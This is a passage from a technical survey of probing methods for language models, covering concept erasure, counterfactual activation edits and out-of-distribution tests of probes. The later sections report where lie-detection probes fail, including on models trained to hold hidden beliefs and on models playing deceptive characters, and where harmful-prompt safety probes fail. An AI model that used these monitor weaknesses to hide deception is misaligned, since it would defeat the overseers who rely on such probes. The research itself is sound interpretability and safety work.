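Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from one earlier layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. When the word was visible, erasing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, reducing performance by 41 points more than random removal did. This differs from the claim that BERT works like a pipeline, which placed parts of speech in the early layers. When the word was hidden, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could predict them accurately only toward the end of the network.

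Part of the difference between layers may arise because later layers restore erased information. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 after erasure from a higher layer. Later layers can evidently recover much of what an early erasure hides, so a small effect in an early layer doesn't show that the network makes no use of the property there. Recovery can't explain the whole pattern, because no layers follow layer 12, yet erasure there did less damage than at layer 11.

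### Erasers that remove less

INLP can delete far more than it needs to. Suppose a label y and some unrelated noise e are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the activation is (y + e, e). A linear probe can recover the label perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so INLP removes the direction (1, −1). This leaves (y/2 + e, y/2 + e), from which a probe can still predict the label with 75% accuracy. A second round then removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves (0, 0) and erases the noise along with the label.

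Mean projection avoids this by removing the direction between the class means. In the example, the average activation is (1, 0) when y = 1 and (−1, 0) when y = −1. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, e), which contains the noise but not the label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed the method and found that one projection hid the gender information in word vectors about as well as INLP's many projections, while changing the similarities between other words less.

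Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead treated erasure as a contest in which one side chooses a projection that removes at most k directions and the other trains the best linear probe on what remains. In the example with k = 1, the best projection again removes (1, 0). The paper proves that removing one direction is enough for linear regression with a single target, and that INLP generally removes a different direction first. The researchers had no exact formula for classification, so their method, R-LACE, approximates the solution through repeated small adjustments.

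*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can't achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because the loss is convex, so a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, the probe can do no better than giving that mean's prediction to every input.

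Many linear edits make the class means equal, and the LEACE method is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For two classes, it is

h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where c is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, this turns (y + e, e) into (e, e), so it subtracts the label and keeps the noise in both entries. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection and 3 for INLP.

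Mean projection gives the same guarantee if it removes every direction in which the class means differ. Even after this "perfect erasure", a probe can sometimes predict the property better than chance. In the earlier example of a property that holds when exactly one of two bits is 1, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would leave the activations unchanged. A linear probe can still classify 75% of them correctly, and a nonlinear probe can classify all of them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can be informative, as measured by AUROC, even when the class means are equal.

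The guarantee also holds only for the dataset as a whole. A probe that fails to predict gender across all professions may still succeed among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem with INLP, and in some experiments they trained each round's probe on people from a single profession.

### How much the choice of eraser matters

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three properties with different erasers. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in percent, starting from 94.1, with the word visible:

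| | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

INLP needed 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE needed 41, 45 and 12. For dependency labels and the 45 tags, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the labels back, accuracy recovered to nearly 97% after either of these methods, but only to 87.1% for dependency labels after INLP.

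The better erasers support the claim that BERT uses these properties, but suggest that the original experiment exaggerated the effects. Erasing the 12 parts of speech reduced performance by 32 points in the original experiment and only 4 with LEACE. Dependency labels looked like the most important property under INLP, but the 45 tags look much more important under LEACE.

The random control is also a much weaker test when the erasure is small. Twelve random directions out of 768 carry less than 2% of an activation's variance on average, so removing them does almost nothing. The directions between class means may carry much more. A loss larger than the control's therefore shows that BERT relies on the removed directions, but not necessarily on the part-of-speech information in them.

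*LEACE* compares two methods of erasing part-of-speech information across BERT's layers. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11, which Elazar and colleagues had also identified.

Because LEACE does so little damage, it can erase parts of speech from every layer of a model, which stops later layers from restoring them in linear form. The same paper calls this concept scrubbing. Scrubbing with LEACE raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods hide parts of speech from linear probes to the same standard, so the extra loss from SAL must come from damage to other information.

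LEACE probably causes some damage of this kind too. It raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57, higher than the 2.66 of a predictor based only on how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that predictor.

### When removal hurts

When removing a property harms a network's performance, the network may not have used that property, because the removal can also damage correlated features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed how this happens in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes profession, the second encodes gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first entry alone. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, a gender probe may give weight to both entries and learn w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out w turns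 (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and (2, −1) into (1.76, −1.32). The two activations had the same profession value before the projection but have different ones after it, so the classifier now depends on gender. For (0.5, 1), the first entry becomes −0.16, which changes the classifier's prediction.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the probe may use profession even if gender alone separates the classes perfectly. Probes are often trained to maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If profession helps to separate those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin.

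They then tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use the property being removed. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and INLP removed information about whether negation words such as "never" were present. If the method were sound, the classifier's accuracy should have stayed the same. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in INLP's training data, the classifier ended up guessing at random. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the classifier relied on negation.

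Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Another experiment used INLP to remove sentence length from the representations of a classifier that detected number words. When accuracy first began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

Newer erasure methods can also remove information correlated with the property. LEACE removes all correlation between the activations and the property, so erasing gender also alters the profession feature if the two are correlated in the data. A balanced dataset helps, but it is hard to build for parts of speech because some words, such as "the", are always the same part of speech. Giving the model the property's labels after erasure is only a partial check, since the labels can also substitute for correlated information that was erased.

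### When removal makes no difference

The opposite inference, that a network doesn't use a property if removing it doesn't hurt performance, fails when the network can still read the property from information the eraser left behind. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested this inference on a task where they knew which properties mattered. In each example, a noun phrase is replaced with a more general, more specific or unrelated one, and the model predicts whether the new sentence follows from the original. "I have an animal" follows from "I have a dog", but "I don't have a dog" follows from "I don't have an animal". The answer depends only on the relation between the two phrases and on the direction of inference that the context allows.

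Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to erase these properties from the activation that a RoBERTa model passes to its final classifier. The model's accuracy was 79.8% before the erasure, within 0.1 points of that after they removed either property, and 80.1% after they removed both. They also erased the correct answer. This lowered a linear probe's accuracy in predicting the answer from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model still got 78.2% of the examples right. By the logic of amnesic probing, this result would mean that the model doesn't use information about the correct answer to make its predictions.

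They attribute this to redundancy, since INLP removed few directions from a large activation. They also dismiss nonlinear information as an explanation, arguing that the final classifier is linear. But a linear classifier is itself a linear probe, so it could hardly reach 78% accuracy on activations where a newly trained probe reaches 41%. Either INLP's probes missed some linear information, or the final classifier uses nonlinear information. The second explanation is plausible because RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer.

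Rozanova and colleagues propose an alternative, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP finds. The model's accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the answer or for the relation between the phrases. Accuracy rose barely faster with directions for the direction of inference than with random ones. The random results varied widely, and as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy, so a single random control can be misleading.

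The result for phrase boundaries in BERT has similar limits. The final step that chooses a word is linear, so nonlinear copies are less of a concern, but the experiment tested only that step. BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When Elazar and colleagues erased them from the middle layers with the word hidden, prediction became somewhat worse.

Also removing nonlinear information would make a null result more convincing. *Shielded Representations* (2023) does this by training a nonlinear probe in each round and moving each activation along the probe's gradient to its decision boundary. The probes trained this way can no longer recover the property, but a different kind of probe may still do so. According to *LEACE*, earlier nonlinear erasure methods designed to block one family of functions generalized poorly to others. The paper conjectures that no practical method can prevent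 all nonlinear predictors from recovering a property without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

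## Changing probed information along probe directions

In a counterfactual intervention, a researcher changes a property's encoded value, for example from singular to plural, instead of erasing the property. This allows a more specific prediction than erasure, which can show only that the network gets worse without the property. If a network uses the number of the subject "cat" to choose between "runs" and "run", it should switch to "run" once the activation encodes a plural subject. Accidental damage might make the network worse at choosing verbs, but it would rarely make the network consistently choose the wrong form. The edits to Othello boards and to the digits of numbers were counterfactual interventions.

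### Reversing the probe directions

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method called AlterRep, which reuses the directions that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) would remove:

1. Run INLP to get a series of linear probes whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other.
2. Split the activation h into its parts along these directions and the rest, which INLP would leave in place.
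3. Choose the new value. If a probe predicts the old value, reverse the part along its direction. If it already predicts the new value, keep that part as it is.
4. Multiply the parts along the directions by a strength α and add the rest back.

In the earlier example with w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), INLP removed (1.2, 1.6), the part along w, and left (0.8, −0.6). With α = 1, AlterRep reverses the part along w instead of removing it, which gives (0.8, −0.6) − (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.4, −2.2). This is the mirror image of h, and the probe's score changes from 2 to −2. With α = 4, the value used in Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments, the result is (−4, −7), with a score of −8.

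Reversing a direction can affect correlated features, just as removing it can. In Kumar and colleagues' example, where the gender probe has these same weights, the edit reverses the signs of both the gender and profession entries. The predicted profession therefore changes, even though the classifier doesn't use gender.

### Relative clauses in BERT

In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", BERT has to fill the gap with "is" or "are". "The officers love" is a relative clause, so the verb should agree with "skater". Ravfogel and colleagues edited the activation at the gap to encode a position inside or outside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, the "inside" edit should make it favor "are", and the "outside" edit should make it favor "is".

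They trained the probes on generated sentences, 4,800 for each of five types of relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, so the probes were unlikely to pick up singular and plural verb forms along with clause boundaries. The same words occurred inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The researchers kept eight directions and edited one layer at a time.

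In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, unedited BERT-base gave the wrong verb form an average of 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are". The "inside" edit raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered the wrong form's share by up to 16 points. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the wrong form started with over half the probability in all of these sentences, so an edit that merely made BERT less certain would also have lowered its share.

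The controls make it unlikely that a loss of certainty explains the effect of the "inside" edit. The edits made no significant difference when both nouns had the same grammatical number or when there was no relative clause, although a loss of certainty should have raised the error in those cases too. Edits along random directions caused only small changes that didn't fit the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent clause boundaries in a way that is partly shared across types.

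Probes detected the boundaries accurately in every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. Even there, the error reached only about 22%, so BERT still tended to favor the right verb. It may have relied on other cues to the subject, or on boundary information outside the eight directions. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that later nonlinear layers may transform an edit in unexpected ways, which makes the negative results harder to interpret.

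### Following a probe's gradient

Because a nonlinear probe has no single direction to reverse, a researcher can instead change activations by following the gradient of the probe's loss, as in the first edits to a model's representation of an Othello board. Giulianelli and colleagues did this in 2018 with a probe for subject-verb agreement, and it improved a language model's predictions. Tucker, Qian and Levy used the approach in 2021 to change the syntactic structure that activations encode.

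The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

h′ = h − ε · sign(∂L/∂h)

As in the Othello edits, L is the probe's loss with the new value treated as the correct label. Here, however, every entry that affects the loss moves by the same amount, ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps every entry within ε of its starting value.

These edits can fail if the network stores a property more than once. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) for a plural subject and (−1, −1) for a singular one. A probe with the weights (1, 0) is perfectly accurate, but its loss doesn't depend on the second entry, so following its gradient might turn (1, 1) into (−1, 1). If the next layer uses only the second entry, the output stays the same, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the subject's number. A weight penalty helps because it favors the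 weights (0.5, 0.5) over (1, 0), and the edit then changes both copies. AlterRep can also change both, since it uses INLP, which can find more than one direction. Neither method helps if the second copy is in another token's activation.

Gradient-based edits, such as those made with FGSM or PGD, can also change the probe's prediction without changing the information the network uses. Researchers originally developed these methods to make classifiers give wrong answers through small changes to their inputs. The prediction of the probe that guided an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked.

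### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, judged edits with validation probes, which they trained separately on other sentences. They used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property that should stay the same was the number of "keys", the noun just before the verb. They chose the validation probes' training data so that the two numbers were independent. They then computed three scores:

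- **Completeness** is the average probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. For erasure, where there is no new value, it measures how close the probe's predictions are to equal probabilities.
- **Selectivity** measures how little the edit changes the predictions for the other property. It is 1 minus the change in the predicted probabilities, divided by the largest possible change. If the probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.
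- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S).

This selectivity differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which compares accuracy on real and random labels. The harmonic mean penalizes an imbalance between the two scores, so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give a reliability of 0.64, below their ordinary average of 0.7. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low.

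The table shows the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. AutoAttack combines several attacks, some of them gradient-based.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
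| R-LACE (erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on BERT's output. At most settings, it lowered accuracy at choosing the verb form from 98.6% to almost zero. Guessing would give 50%, so BERT must have systematically preferred the wrong form, which random damage wouldn't cause. This is strong evidence that BERT's final step uses the edited directions. It is weaker evidence that this step uses the subject's number, because an activation in the last layer may instead encode the form of the coming verb, which nearly always matches the subject's number.

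In layers 1 to 9, the gradient-based methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and FGSM and PGD achieved the best balance of all in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers may encode number less linearly. But they measured the effect on BERT's output only in the last layer, so the scores for earlier layers depend entirely on the validation probes.

The low scores for erasure are also hard to interpret. AlterRep and INLP used the same directions, but AlterRep's completeness was 1.00 and INLP's was 0.33. A score of 0.33 means that after the erasure, the validation probe still assigned either singular or plural an average probability of about 83%. Some information may have remained, or the probe may have made arbitrary predictions on activations unlike any in its training data. Canby and colleagues favor the second explanation, since no English sentence has a subject without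 a grammatical number. If they are right, completeness is a poor measure of how much information an eraser leaves behind. They also didn't test mean projection or LEACE, which do less damage than INLP.

### An edit without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used the language model's gradient instead of the probe's. To change a singular subject to a plural one, their method, HDMI, moves the activation h in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". In the last layer, a token's score is u·h plus a constant, where u is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, so each step adds a multiple of u_are − u_is to h.

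Moving along u_are to raise only the score for "are" could raise the score for "is" even more. If u_is were twice u_are, for example, the score for "is" would rise twice as fast. When Khorasani and colleagues tried this simpler version on Llama 3 8B, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

They compared the reliability of four methods on sentences from the same collection that Canby and colleagues had used:

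| Method | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.47 | 0.61 |

(An appendix gives 0.47 for PGD on Pythia.) On other grammatical tasks, HDMI was usually among the best methods but not always the best. In a task on sentences where a word like "who" stands for a missing subject, HDMI had a reliability of 0.63 on Llama, compared with 0.96 for FGSM. In four tasks, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models. This may be because the property that was supposed to stay the same, the type of a nearby preposition, didn't vary in those sentences, so there was nothing to disturb.

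HDMI picks whatever edit changes the output, so its high reliability isn't evidence that a model uses the subject's number. The output would change even if the model chose its verbs in some other way. Khorasani and colleagues evaluated the edits only with validation probes. Their results show that pushing the model from "is" toward "are" also makes a probe classify the subject as plural. This links the property to the output, but it reverses the usual experiment, in which the researcher changes the property and observes the output. HDMI has the advantage that a redundant copy can't misdirect its edits in the same way, because they depend on what the model uses, not on what a probe uses.

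### Changing the sentence instead

All these methods can produce activations that the network never computes from real text. In the two-dimensional example, AlterRep with α = 4 turned a vector of length 2.2 into one of length 8.1. A network's response to such an activation may reveal little about how it normally works. A researcher also can't easily verify that an edit changed only the intended property, because validation probes cover only the properties someone thought to test.

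In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), Amini, Pimentel and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the sentence and letting the network compute the new activations. Their program finds a noun in a real Spanish sentence, changes its gender or number, and uses the syntax tree to adjust the words that must agree with it. For example, it changes "El programador talentoso escribió el código" to "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", which makes the talented programmer a woman. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled results correct.

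Amini and colleagues then took the difference in activations between the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence and averaged it over many sentences. Comparing the average activations of naturally occurring masculine and feminine sentences would mix the effect of gender with other effects, because those sentences also differ in topic. The paired averages agreed better between two text collections than the unpaired ones did.

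Changing the input shows that gender or number affects the network's activations and outputs, but not where the network uses that information, because the new sentence can alter the activations in every layer. Editing one layer can locate the effect, but only if the edit resembles a real change, which pairs of sentences can help check. Amini and colleagues hid a word that agrees with the noun and added the average gender difference to its activation in a multilingual RoBERTa model. They compared the resulting predictions with those for the rewritten sentence, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For articles and similar words, the edit reduced the average divergence from 4.85 to 0.67, so it reproduced most of the real effect. For number, the edit reduced the divergence from 6.93 to 2.05, and the simple average did slightly better,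 at 1.92.

Adding the changed sentences to the data also exposed a weakness in ordinary probes. The accuracy of probes that predicted a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence fell from over 90% to around 60%. The probes had apparently relied on clues in the rest of the sentence. In "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the woman gave birth to six babies), for example, the words about giving birth suggest a feminine noun, and they stay the same when "la mujer" becomes "el hombre". Some of the drop may come from faulty sentences, since about a quarter of the sampled gender changes were incorrect.

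## Generalization to new data and confounded datasets

An ordinary test set didn't reveal the weakness of the Spanish gender probes, because it contained the same clues as their training data. Suppose that 90% of the harmful prompts in a dataset are longer than 50 words, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a probe that only measures length is 90% accurate. On another dataset where harmful and harmless prompts have similar lengths, the probe's accuracy is 50%, and if the harmless prompts are usually the long ones, it can fall to 10%. Researchers therefore also test probes out of distribution, on data that differs from the training data in source, topic, format or language.

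### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a language model's activations reveal whether a statement is true. They gave a model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and trained a small nonlinear network on the activations. Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and searches for a direction along which the two activations in each pair are far apart.

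Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For example, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on statements with the word "not".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that such probes may detect close associations, such as the one between Paris and France. A statement linking closely associated terms tends to be true if it is affirmative and false if it is negated. For statements that a city is in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the statement. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in".

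Suppose an activation has one entry for truth, which is 1 or −1, and one for association, which is 2 or −2. A probe can use the average activation of true statements minus the average activation of false statements as its weights. Its weights are (2, 4) if it is trained on the two affirmative statements below and (2, 0) if it is trained on all four statements.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on all four |
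|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe gets both negated statements wrong, even though a direction in the activations perfectly separates true statements from false ones. Training on more affirmative statements wouldn't fix this, but training on negated statements does, because truth and association are no longer correlated in the training data.

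If truth has strength p and association has strength q, true affirmative statements separate from false ones along (p, q), and true negated statements separate from false ones along (p, −q). The dot product of these directions is p² − q², so they are more than 90° apart when association is stronger, perpendicular when the strengths are equal, and less than 90° apart when truth is stronger. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence across the layers of Llama 2 13B. Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and finally in the same direction. Statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model.

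In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large language models linearly represent whether factual statements are true, and that probes can transfer between datasets with different topics and structures. They limited this claim to simple, unambiguous statements. To check that the probes didn't merely detect probable text, the researchers also used nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word.

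*Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) describes a two-dimensional subspace for truth. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, while the other reverses for negated statements, much like association in the example. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, the resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

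### Mass-mean probes

The weights in the Paris example come from what Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements, its direction and predicted probability are

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(h) = σ(θ·h)

Mean projection erases this direction. Logistic regression can find a different one, even without a confound. Suppose an activation is t(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes. The mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. Logistic regression without a weight penalty moves toward (0.8, −0.6), which has the widest margin because it cancels f.

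Both directions classify every example correctly, but they have different effects when added to an activation. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises t by 1.25 but also lowers the unrelated feature f by 0.75. This may explain why Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean directions affected the models' outputs more than the directions from other probes did.

The mass-mean probe can classify less accurately than logistic regression. If f were 2 or −2 in another dataset, the mass-mean probe would get half of the examples wrong, while logistic regression would still get them all right. For test data like the training data, Marks and Tegmark therefore use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the within-class covariance of the activations. This correction cancels f as well, and makes the method equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*,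 the mass-mean probe was less accurate than logistic regression on Llama 2 7B but about equally accurate on the 13B and 70B models. The mass-mean probe doesn't protect against confounds, because the difference between the means includes everything that differs between the classes on average.

### Later tests of truth and lie probes

The results from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because later tests used larger models and more varied lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If false answers come with one prompt and true answers with another, a probe can score well by recognizing the prompt.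 Comparing answers from the same character removes that shortcut. Bürger co-authored the study, which calls current lie-detection probes "far from reliable".

Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) compared four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and honest answers) of 0.82. The comparison partly favors this detector, since Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

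A probe may also track whether a model recalls the relevant facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that internal states mainly reflect this recall, not truthfulness. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) proposes testing a probe's coherence by placing a statement after premises that are either affirmed or negated. If the probe's truth values for the statement aren't coherent across these contexts, the probe hasn't found what the model believes, however accurate it is on isolated facts.

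### Harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the last token's activation in the last layer. Each training set combined harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with harmful prompts from one other dataset. The first column of results shows accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. The other columns show accuracy on new datasets, each containing only harmless or only harmful prompts.

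| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The fall from 98.8% to 7.5% compares accuracy with the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught. A probe that called everything harmless would score 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly, so averaging the two results gives a fairer comparison with the original accuracy. For Gemma, the averages are 57% and 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

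A poorly placed threshold could produce such a result even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. If all scores fell by the same amount on the new data, the probe would miss many harmful prompts but also raise fewer false alarms. A uniform drop doesn't fit the results for Gemma's probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, which at this threshold flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts (9.4%) than of the harmful HarmBench prompts (7.5%).

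Wang and colleagues then tested how well the words alone predict the labels by training a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words and short word sequences (n-grams). Its accuracy on data from the same sources was 84% to 100%, usually over 95%. A probe's 99% accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harmfulness. But the n-gram scores don't show that the probe uses the same words, because two classifiers can succeed for different reasons.

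Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in prompts but keep the sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. For Gemma, a probe trained on Alpaca and HarmBench was 98.6% accurate on the original data but classified only 24.5% of the altered prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased those prompts, the probe classified 90.5% as harmless. Wang and colleagues interpret this recovery as proof that the probe depends on the form of the instructions. However, the probes in the table classified most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless, so this probe might do the same with almost any unfamiliar text. The errors on the altered prompts are stronger evidence, as are the false alarms for 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

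Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on new data, and a small nonlinear probe also failed on the altered prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma directly whether prompts were harmful, it classified 98.5% of HarmBench prompts and all Dolly prompts correctly. The model can therefore make the distinction, though it may compute the answer only when asked. Every probe was trained on only one harmful and one harmless source, so the experiments don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing.

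### Training on several sources

Training on several sources makes it harder for a probe to rely on the peculiarities of one, but the probe may still not generalize to new sources. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages to predict language learners' proficiency, labeled from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They measured agreement between predictions and labels with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones.

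They compared the probes with a text-only baseline that used just each essay's length, average sentence length and average word length. In one test, both the training and test data came from all nine collections. In the other, they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth.

| | Mixed collections | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
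| Probes' advantage | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The probes' score fell by 35% (the paper gives 37.9%), and most of their advantage over the baseline disappeared. In the mixed test, recognizing which collection an essay comes from helps a probe predict the essay's level. In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays are labeled A2 or B1, while in one English collection 76% are labeled B2 or higher. A probe can therefore use the language or topic of an essay to narrow down the level without measuring proficiency.

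Part of the drop may come from the use of kappa, which measures errors relative to the spread of the labels. The same size of error gives a lower kappa in a collection with a narrow range of levels. This would lower the baseline's score too, but the probes' scores fell further.

Text-only baselines don't always account for a probe's success. Lugoloobi and colleagues used linear probes to predict how difficult math problems are for people, and the predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true difficulty. A model based on word counts, with more weight on rare words, reached 0.72 to 0.74, and problem length reached 0.15. The probes therefore used information beyond the words in the problem, although the words were a much stronger baseline than length. When the task was to predict whether the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B would solve a problem on its first attempt, length alone had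 an average AUROC of 0.73, better than the linear probe's 0.68.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs remove confounds by keeping everything except the label as constant as possible. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used them to train deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B. In each pair, the same true fact, with its last five words removed, followed an instruction to be honest in one version and an instruction to be deceptive in the other. The probe received only the activations on the fact's tokens, so it couldn't use differences in topic or wording. But those activations can still carry information about the earlier instruction, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction to deceive instead of an intention to deceive.

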